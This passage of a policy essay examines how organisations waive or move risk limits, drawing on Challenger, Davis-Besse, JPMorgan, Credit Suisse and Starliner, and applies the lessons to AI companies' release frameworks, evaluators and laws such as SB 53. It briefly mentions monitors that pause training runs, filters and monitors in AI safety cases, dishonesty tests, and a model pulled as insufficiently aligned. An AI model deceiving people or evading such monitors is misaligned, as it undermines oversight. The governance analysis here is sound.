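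The American system also uses a risk threshold directly. Under federal guidelines, councils should choose an acceptable probability of overfishing, no higher than 50%, which scientists use to work out how large a catch to recommend. If the scientists think a catch of 10,000 tonnes has a 50% chance of causing overfishing, but the council accepts only a 30% chance, they might recommend 9,000 tonnes. The council can't set a limit above their recommendation.

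American catch limits unsurprisingly stay below the scientific advice, since the law forbids limits above it. Pressure for higher limits can shift to the advice instead. In the example, a council that wanted 10,000 tonnes could accept a 50% chance of overfishing, or hope for a more optimistic estimate from the scientists it appoints. European ministers have less need to influence their scientists, because they can accept an unwelcome estimate and still set a higher limit.

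The binding rule's effect on actual catches is less clear. US law also requires measures to keep catches within the limit, such as closing a fishery early. In Europe, boats could for years throw unwanted fish back, often dead, without counting them against their quotas, so even a limit that matched the advice did not guarantee a safe catch. Overfishing has become less common in US waters since the law, but a 1996 law had already required councils to rebuild depleted stocks. Fishing pressure also fell in the north-east Atlantic, where European ministers kept their discretion.

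### What an override costs

| Rule | Could people override it? | What did an override cost them? | Did anyone record it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's bail presumption | Yes | A few words on the phone | Yes, in court data | The median judge overrode it about two-thirds of the time |
| Kentucky's automatic release | Judges did not make the decision | Not applicable | Not applicable | 43% fewer hours in detention |
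| Go-around after an unstable approach | Not on paper | Usually nothing | Often, in flight data | Pilots followed it about 3% of the time |
| EU scientific advice on catches | Yes | Some public criticism | Yes, in published limits | Limits about 20% above the advice on average |
| US scientific limits on catches | No | Rejection by the federal government or a lawsuit | Yes, in published limits | Limits at or below the advice |

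How strictly a rule is worded is a poor guide to how often people follow it. Under airline manuals, pilots "must" go around when an approach is unstable, but they almost never do. Kentucky's judges followed their rule more often, although it was only a presumption. Likewise, the strict wording of an AI company's promise to halt development at a critical level is a poor guide to whether the company will keep it.

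Records don't seem to be enough either. Airlines can see unstable landings in their flight data, and European ministers publicly set fishing limits above the advice year after year. A record makes it possible to impose consequences on people who override a rule, but someone still has to impose them. In New Jersey, judges owed their jobs to governors who wanted the reform to work. American fishery councils know that a limit above the advice is unlawful. Airline managers had the authority to act but mostly didn't use it.

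The rules that left the least room for overrides most clearly changed the decisions they governed, but they aren't necessarily the best rules. Requiring pilots to go around after every unstable approach would sometimes force them to take the more dangerous option, and automatic release led more people to miss court. A strict rule needs a well-placed threshold because nobody can override it when it gives the wrong result in an individual case.

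Each of these fields has enough decisions to calculate how often people follow the rule, whereas a single AI company may have only a few models a year that come near a threshold. The company could still publish how many times a model reached a threshold, how many times it did what its framework required, and why it made any exceptions. Over several years and several companies, outsiders would begin to see whether exceptions were rare or, as with unstable approaches, normal.

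## Inquiries into limits that were waived, moved or ignored

Court records and flight data show how often people break a rule, but rarely what they said to each other beforehand. Inquiries after a disaster or a huge loss show more of this, because investigators can question those involved and read their internal messages. Four such inquiries, into a space shuttle, a nuclear reactor and two banks, describe organisations that had both a warning and a limit and carried on anyway.

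### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second meant as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the decisions about these rings to the 1970s.

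Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by 53 thousandths of an inch. When more rings came back damaged in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 90 thousandths at most, and a laboratory test suggested that a ring would still seal with 95 thousandths missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying, in effect moving its limit from zero to 90 thousandths.

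A flight in April 1985 went far beyond that. In the joint at one booster's nozzle, the first ring lost 171 thousandths of an inch and never sealed, and the gas began to erode the second. Thiokol's latest model had predicted a loss of no more than 70 thousandths. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status that required NASA to resolve the problem, or have good reason to think it would not recur, before the next launch.

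Mulloy then waived the constraint for the next six flights. He testified that he waived it for Challenger too, though the commission found no record of this. He had the authority to impose and lift the constraint. He took it to mean that his team must present the latest data before each flight and check that the damage was still within past experience.

Mulloy went ahead because he believed that the leak test before the April flight had used too little air pressure to detect a faulty ring, and that doubling the pressure would solve this. But the test air also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Each percentage is based on fewer than ten flights, but Mulloy and Thiokol knew that the test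 could cause the damage.

NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but the senior officials in charge of Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the problem in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the chairman asked the engineer behind the request why he had made it, the engineer replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why the constraint didn't come up at Challenger's readiness review.

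The main failure was the override, but NASA had weakened the limit well before Mulloy waived it. The limit concerned the nozzle joint, while the joint that failed on Challenger was between two segments of the booster's casing. Enforcing the limit would still have grounded the shuttle until someone had dealt with the nozzle joint.

### A limit proposed the night before

The day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest rings on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and they had suffered some of the worst damage so far. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. In a conference call that evening, the company recommended against launching below 53°F.

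NASA had written criteria for launching, but none covered the temperature of the joints. According to the Rogers Commission, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. Another Marshall manager said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, though he would not go against it. Thiokol's managers left the call, conferred for half an hour and came back in favour of launching. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative, so none was there to object.

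Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, first advised against the launch and then changed his mind. He testified that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. With the burden of proof reversed, Thiokol treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch rather than to wait.

Cold was more strongly linked to ring damage than anyone on the call realised. Managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at a wide range of temperatures. The commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, as did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

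A written launch criterion for the rings might at least have made Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, aware of the problem. In another call, at about 11.30 that night, Mulloy told him that the weather at sea was too rough for ships to recover the boosters promptly. Mulloy had to raise this because a launch criterion covered it. He did not mention the argument about the rings, which had ended about 15 minutes earlier. No criterion covered them, and he considered the matter settled at his own level. The criterion for the weather at sea was only advisory, and Aldrich decided to launch anyway.

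The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if the criteria had included a minimum of 53°F. His testimony directly supports setting a threshold in advance, but he gave it after seven people had died, when he could hardly have said anything else. NASA might also have waived a temperature limit, as it waived the constraint.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000.

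If the managers' estimate had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance of losing at least one in the first 25 flights, and Challenger was lost on the 25th. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

If NASA had set a risk threshold of 1 in 1,000 per flight, whether the shuttle could fly would have depended on whose estimate NASA used. NASA would have had to ground it under the engineers' estimate but could have flown it under the managers', which was a hundredth of the threshold.

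Past launches should have made the managers doubt their figure. Feynman cites a study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 4% of which had failed. He thought special care might bring the failure rate of a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

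Feynman also found that NASA had moved limits for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule seems to have been that NASA could use an engine for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. Then turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds, below the limit NASA had set.

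NASA also stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only blades that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI company could similarly loosen a capability threshold, for instance by deciding that a model's help with a weapon isn't "meaningful" unless a novice can finish every step.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In late 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running even though the NRC's own estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted. CBS News reported that Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for an inspection that autumn because of cracks in the nozzles on the reactor's lid. The NRC wanted the inspection done by the end of the year, but the plant's owner wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the spring, and they compromised on 16 February 2002.

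*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no specific guidance on when to make a plant shut down. Its staff instead used guidance for deciding whether to let a plant change the terms of its licence. Under that guidance, the NRC would not normally accept a change that raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by more than 1 in 100,000. The staff did not always follow the guidance and mostly did not record how they had applied it. GAO concluded that the staff's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded what the NRC generally accepted.

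After the plant shut down, workers found that leaking coolant had corroded a hole through the carbon steel of the lid. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, only a stainless steel lining 3/16 of an inch (5 mm) thick held back the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged. The lining didn't break and no accident followed, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

The NRC's decision is easier to defend than the hole suggests, because it delayed the shutdown by only 47 days. If the cracks raised the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 20,000 (an invented figure, five times the usual maximum), the extra chance over 47 days would be about 1 in 155,000. A regulator could reasonably weigh that against the cost of shutting down early. But the staff kept such poor records that outsiders could not tell whether the staff had weighed the risk this way or had just given in to the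 owner.

The estimate also covered cracked nozzles but not a large hole that nobody had found. GAO reported that NRC inspectors knew about signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully communicate them. The NRC (2004) replied that the draft report did not give a balanced view of its actions.

NIRS goes further than GAO and claims that the NRC knowingly violated its own safety policies. GAO's findings also fit a less sinister explanation, that the NRC had no rule for this decision, so it borrowed one and treated it as advice. If so, the limit failed because nothing obliged the NRC to act when its risk estimate exceeded it.

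### A new model at JPMorgan

In January 2012 a JPMorgan Chase unit in London got back under its risk limit by changing how it calculated the risk. The unit had bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. One of its risk measures was "value at risk", the estimated loss it should exceed on only one trading day in twenty.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the bank handled a breach of its risk limits in January 2012. The Chief Investment Office's value at risk rose above its limit of $95m and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125m. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140m. Compliance Week reports that the investigation took nine months and covered nearly 90,000 documents,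 including emails and phone transcripts.

At the end of the month, the unit switched to a new model, which cut its value at risk from $132m to $66m. The unit went from $37m over its limit to $29m under it without selling anything. Its traders roughly tripled the size of the portfolio over the first three months of the year.

The new model relied on staff copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and JPMorgan's own review later found a formula error that made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated its first-quarter value at risk at nearly twice the published figure.

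None of this proves that the unit adopted the model in bad faith. Work on it had started before the breach, and the old model might have overstated the risk. But a new model that doubled the estimate would probably have faced harder questions than one that halved it. An AI company would be in the same position if its analysts proposed a better risk model just after a bad result. It could guard against the temptation to accept a lower estimate too easily by judging the current release with the old model.

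The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. One measure estimated that the unit would lose $6.3bn in an extremely bad year, and the unit's chief risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2bn. The match is partly a coincidence, because a loss of that size was supposed to be extremely rare, but the bank could have investigated the figure before dismissing it. Dawn reports the subcommittee's finding that senior managers heard about the bad bets for months and did little to control them.

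JPMorgan's controls failed in two ways in the same month, when executives raised the limit for the whole bank and the unit's new model lowered the risk estimate.

### Thirty-five weeks over the limit at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse lost $5.5bn when one client, Archegos Capital Management, collapsed in March 2021. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and used money borrowed from several banks to bet on a small number of shares. When the shares fell, it couldn't pay the banks what it owed. Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate.

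Archegos Capital Management exceeded a Credit Suisse risk limit for months without anyone at the bank needing to hide the risk. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes a limit on how much the bank could lose on Archegos if markets fell. By 16 July 2020 the estimated loss was over $600m, more than 240% of the limit, and within a week it was $828m. Archegos was over the limit in almost all of the roughly 35 weeks from then until it collapsed.

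A second measure was an even clearer warning. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) reports that in August 2020 the bank calculated its "potential exposure" to Archegos at about $530m, against a limit of $20m. Axios also lists seven teams and committees whose job included watching for such risks. The investigators concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous".

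The exposure could grow without anyone approving it, because of how the bank calculated the client's deposit. The PRA, a UK banking regulator, notes that Archegos's main portfolio was "statically margined". Suppose a client deposits $10m against shares worth $100m, and the share price doubles. The bank is exposed to a fall in shares worth $200m, but the required deposit is still $10m, which is 5% of their value instead of 10%. The usual remedy is to make the deposit rise with the value of the shares.

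Credit Suisse had several chances to act. In spring 2020 the value of Archegos's investments fell from about $3.5bn to $2bn, which gave the bank the right to end the contracts. Risk staff instead asked the business side whether it was comfortable with the existing deposits, and it said it was. A committee that oversaw such clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not discuss it again until March 2021, the month it collapsed.

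The main lesson of Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* is that the bank feared losing the client more than it feared the risk. This made no sense for the bank as a whole, which earned about $16m from Archegos in 2020 and would have needed more than 340 such years to make up the loss. But an employee who demanded a larger deposit might have lost the client immediately, to guard against a collapse that might never have happened.

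Here too, breaking the limit had no consequence beyond emails and meetings. It did not force Archegos to reduce its positions or put up more money. A rule requiring the client to do one or the other within five days would have made the business side have the conversation it was avoiding.

### Starliner comes back empty

In August 2024 NASA again had to decide whether a spacecraft was safe enough for its crew. Boeing's Starliner capsule had taken two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June on a test flight, and five of its small thrusters had malfunctioned during the approach. Ground tests reproduced the problem. A Teflon seal had expanded in the heat and restricted the flow to the thruster, SpaceNews reported, but engineers did not understand the process well enough to know whether it would happen again on the way home.

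NASA had planned to bring a new model of the thrusters and updated risk assessments to a review by senior officials (NASA, 2024). On 24 August, after that review, NASA announced that Starliner would return without the astronauts, who would come home months later in a SpaceX capsule. The representatives at the review were unanimous, according to Payload's *NASA Finally Chooses Dragon for Starliner Crew Return*.

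NASA seems to have relied on judgement rather than on its numerical limit for these spacecraft, a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission to the station. Astronomy's *NASA announces Boeing Starliner will return to Earth without crew* quotes Steve Stich, who managed the programme, as saying that there was "just too much uncertainty in the prediction of the thrusters". He added that NASA would probably have decided differently if it had been able to predict them accurately. Without an estimate it trusted, NASA had little to compare with the limit.

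NASA still applied a kind of rule. It said in a statement, reprinted in TechPlugged's *NASA Decides to Bring Starliner Spacecraft Back to Earth Without Crew*, that the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its safety requirements. Anyone who wanted to put the crew on board therefore had to show that it was safe, which was the burden of proof that Lund had forgotten in 1986. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 also put the burden of proof on those arguing that it was safe.

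The Starliner decision was easier than many, because NASA had another way to bring the astronauts home. But Challenger's managers also had an easy alternative, which was to wait for a warmer day. They feared a lasting limit of 53°F, which Mulloy thought might prevent a launch until April. When NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, explained the Starliner decision, he referred to the losses of Challenger and of Columbia, the shuttle destroyed in 2003. Nobody can tell how much of NASA's caution in 2024 came from its rules and how much from the memory of the 14 deaths in those two accidents.

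Starliner's safe landing in September 2024 doesn't show that the decision was a mistake. Even if the chance of a fatal failure had been as high as 1 in 20, the capsule would have landed safely 19 times out of 20.

| Case | Estimate | Limit | Who saw both | Decision and outcome | Failure point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, seals | Erosion far beyond the model's maximum | No launch until NASA resolved the problem | Mulloy and his team | Six recorded waivers, then seven deaths | Override, after the limit had already moved |
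| Challenger, cold | Engineers' warning, without a probability | None in writing; 53°F proposed the night before | Thiokol and Marshall managers | Launched at well below 53°F | The cold was outside the scope of the rules |
| Davis-Besse | Above the level the NRC generally accepted | Guidance borrowed from licence changes | NRC staff | Shutdown delayed; a hole but no accident | No consequence attached |
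| JPMorgan | Value at risk of $132m, then $66m | $95m for the unit | The unit's managers and senior executives | Trading continued; $6.2bn lost | Estimate lowered, bank's limit raised |
| Credit Suisse | Possible loss of $828m | About $250m | Business and risk staff | No effective action; $5.5bn lost | No consequence attached |
| Starliner | Too uncertain for NASA to rely on | 1 in 270, and agreement among experts | Senior NASA officials | Returned empty and landed safely | None |

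### Warnings that nobody investigates

The first four cases are a poor guide to how often limits work, because people rarely hold an inquiry when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose engineers in many organisations report 1,000 breaches of a limit. Managers stop work in 900 cases and carry on in the other 100, one of which ends in disaster. Investigators study that one case and find that a manager ignored the limit. Even if they investigated every disaster this way, they might not learn that managers respected the limit 90% of the time, that 99 of the 100 overrides did no visible harm, or whether many of the 900 stoppages were unnecessary.

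Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous. Before the accident, the joints were one worry among many. The NASA official who approved flying without a reliable backup ring in 1983 told the commission that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

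Documents written before the accident are the best protection against hindsight bias. In January 1978, eight years before Challenger's last flight, a memo at Marshall warned that a badly sealed joint could lead to "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Lund that if a joint between the booster's segments failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on the problem. Thiokol set one up in August, but by October he was complaining that management wasn't supporting it.

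## Who estimates, who decides and who can stop a release

Boisjoly could warn his vice president in writing, but he couldn't stop a launch. Most people who estimate the risks of AI models can likewise warn their company but can't stop a release. Whether their estimate affects the decision depends on who reads it, who can overrule it, and whether anyone else would find out that it was overruled.

### Inside OpenAI

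Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, its staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs extra safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on how well these work and how much risk remains. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive. The chief executive decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse that decision.

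This separates the people who estimate from the person who decides, but it gives the advisers little independence. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It could decline to reappoint a member who often objected to releases. The leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". That is sensible in an emergency, but it means the group can't delay a release by saying it needs more time.

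OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, but makes no equally specific promise to record why the leadership rejected the group's advice. Staff may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an employee could spot an override by comparing the recommendation with what the company did. Outsiders depend on the reasons OpenAI publishes for major releases, and OpenAI may redact those reasons. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't specifically require anyone to tell the committee about overrides.

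The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 also cover use by its own staff. The company says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but doesn't say how often this happens.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised in internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is the best evidence that a warning can reach OpenAI's leadership. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. That fits a process that works as intended, but outsiders don't know what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone senior argued for release.

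### The preparedness team and the time to test

In early 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that its preparedness team was responsible for "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, though Constantin first published the story without asking OpenAI for comment.

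The two sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks. Specialists may well produce better estimates this way, because they work with the people who know the subject. But this arrangement may leave nobody to add up the risks. A model just below the threshold in both cybersecurity and self-improvement could be more worrying than a model just above one of them. Jain could add up the risks if she has the time and staff.

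Estimates also depend on how long people have to make them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

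Some of that efficiency is surely real, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But testers need time to find new ways to misuse a model, and a week without finding one is weak evidence that none exists. The effect of shorter testing depends on the company's rule. If safeguards apply only once testers find a dangerous capability, less testing makes release easier. If safeguards apply until testers can rule that capability out, as they did for Claude Opus 4, a company that cuts testing short still has to add them.

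### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. A safety case for an AI model might claim that the chance of the model contributing to a mass-casualty attack is below 1 in 10,000 per year. That claim would rest on narrower ones, for instance that filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and that monitors catch most people who get past the filters. Test results would support each of these narrower claims, and a reviewer could challenge any of them.

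The format puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as NASA did with Starliner, but it still needs a threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must first decide what risk is unacceptable. Without the figure of 1 in 10,000, the reviewer in the example could agree with all the evidence and still not know whether to approve the model.

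OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning only if they have structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

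One of the guidelines would take the decision to stop a run away from committees. As The Indian Express describes it, a monitoring system would alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it led to harm, so nobody would have to persuade a manager to stop it. Another proposal is to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, so that a later investigation could establish what the company knew.

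A company that writes its own safety case can also convince itself that a flawed case is sound. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and said that people had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI companies will also be tempted to assume that their models are safe, especially if the staff who write the safety case also built the model.

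### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure the company follows its policy. Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision, the underlying report and any internal objections with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This protects against a hidden override better than OpenAI's rule does, because the objections go to people who didn't make the decision.

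Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its directors. In the worked example, directors answerable only to shareholders would approve a release that earned the company $1.5bn, while directors chosen by the trustees might give more weight to the $3bn net loss to society. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Choosing directors is also a slow way to influence a release decision due within days.

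Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 the following month. That may have been reasonable at a "low" risk, but outsiders can't tell what rating would have led Anthropic to stop the release.

At Google DeepMind, internal councils make the decision. Version 2 of its safety framework, from February 2025, named three that might be involved: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. A model that had reached a critical level could go on general release only after the appropriate council found its safety case adequate. Such a council can block a release, so on paper it has more power than a group that only advises, but its members work for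 the company that wants to release the model.

| Framework | Who writes the estimate? | Who makes the final decision? | Must anyone record an override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a named deputy | The group's advice, yes; the leadership's reasons for rejecting it, not explicitly |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Staff, in a capability report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes: the decision and internal feedback go to the board and the Trust |
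| Google DeepMind, version 2 | Staff, in a safety case | An internal council | Not specified |

### Evaluators and auditors

Early safety policies provided for little outside scrutiny. An older edition of METR's comparison found that all three policies it covered expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Under OpenAI's current framework, the company decides whether a release warrants outside testing, which also depends on whether suitable testers are available.

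*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a stronger arrangement in September, in which outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

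An evaluator with this access could see things that a yearly auditor would miss. If analysts put the risk at 5% in March and 1.9% in April, the evaluator could ask what had changed. The evaluator could also notice staff using a model that the company had not yet approved. But the companies may be giving less access than they promised. thezvi writes that they are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

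Evaluators also lack the power to stop a release. They can make an override embarrassing for the company if they are allowed to report it to the public or a regulator, but if they can report only to the company's managers, they add little to what its own safety staff could do. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also end it when it becomes inconvenient, much as a plant in Gujarat could once choose a more lenient auditor.

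Experts in two surveys strongly favoured outside checks. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 possible practices, and 51 responded. About 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of models, restrict how people use them, and have people try to break their safeguards. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Third-party audits before deployment were among the most popular, along with risk assessments and reporting of safety incidents.

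These surveys show broad agreement on how to produce and check an estimate, but they are less useful for deciding what to do with it. A company could adopt all five of the practices with 98% support, learn that its model is dangerous, and still release it.

### Staff who report a breach

An analyst who sees a manager change a risk estimate from 5% to 1.9% may be the only person able to report it. OpenAI lets employees report suspected breaches of its framework under an internal policy and promises to investigate. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offered an anonymous channel. Both rely on the company to act on reports about its own conduct, so staff also need to be able to report to someone outside the company.

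Employees haven't always been free to warn the public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Under those terms, a departing employee with $2m in shares would have had to risk losing them to stay free to criticise the company publicly.

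California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees who report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so it would cover an analyst who estimates those risks but perhaps not an engineer on another team who learned of the same danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

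### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, but it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. Companies choose their own under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Under Measure 4.1, as the Future of Life Institute paraphrases it, a company sets clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, explains how they guide its decisions, and adds a safety margin. The company then proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2).

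Together these measures have the form of a threshold with a decision rule, but the company picks the threshold and judges whether it has met it. The company may also define the threshold by capability alone. When the institute compared five companies' frameworks with Measure 4.1 in late 2025, it found mostly qualitative thresholds. Anthropic had said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for biological and similar weapons. xAI did set numerical thresholds, which required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute noted that xAI hadn't tied either number to a particular threat or safeguard.

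The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The company in the worked example stood to gain $1.5bn, so a 3% fine would cancel the gain only if its turnover were at least $50bn and the fine were certain. The Commission's power to make a company restrict or withdraw a model is probably the greater threat, because using it would take away the profit.

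Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has instead required large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, and follow what they have written. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and it is harder for a company to change a limit quietly. But a company may set its thresholds wherever it likes, and the maximum penalty is $1m per violation, less than a thousandth of the $1.5bn.

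Companies have a reason to promise less when a law makes them keep their promises. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to comply with the law and another for their own use. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties and a separate *Preparedness Framework*, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Having two documents is not improper, but a company that broke only the more ambitious one might not have broken the law.

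An early dispute shows why a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity but had not applied the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework lists for large-scale internal use at that level. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had no sign this model could. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but not when it lists the safeguards. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty in this case or any other under SB 53.

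New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and, like California's law, requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the New York and California laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. By June 2026 he thought transparency was no longer enough, and wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

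| Rule | Who sets the threshold? | Must a company follow its own framework? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
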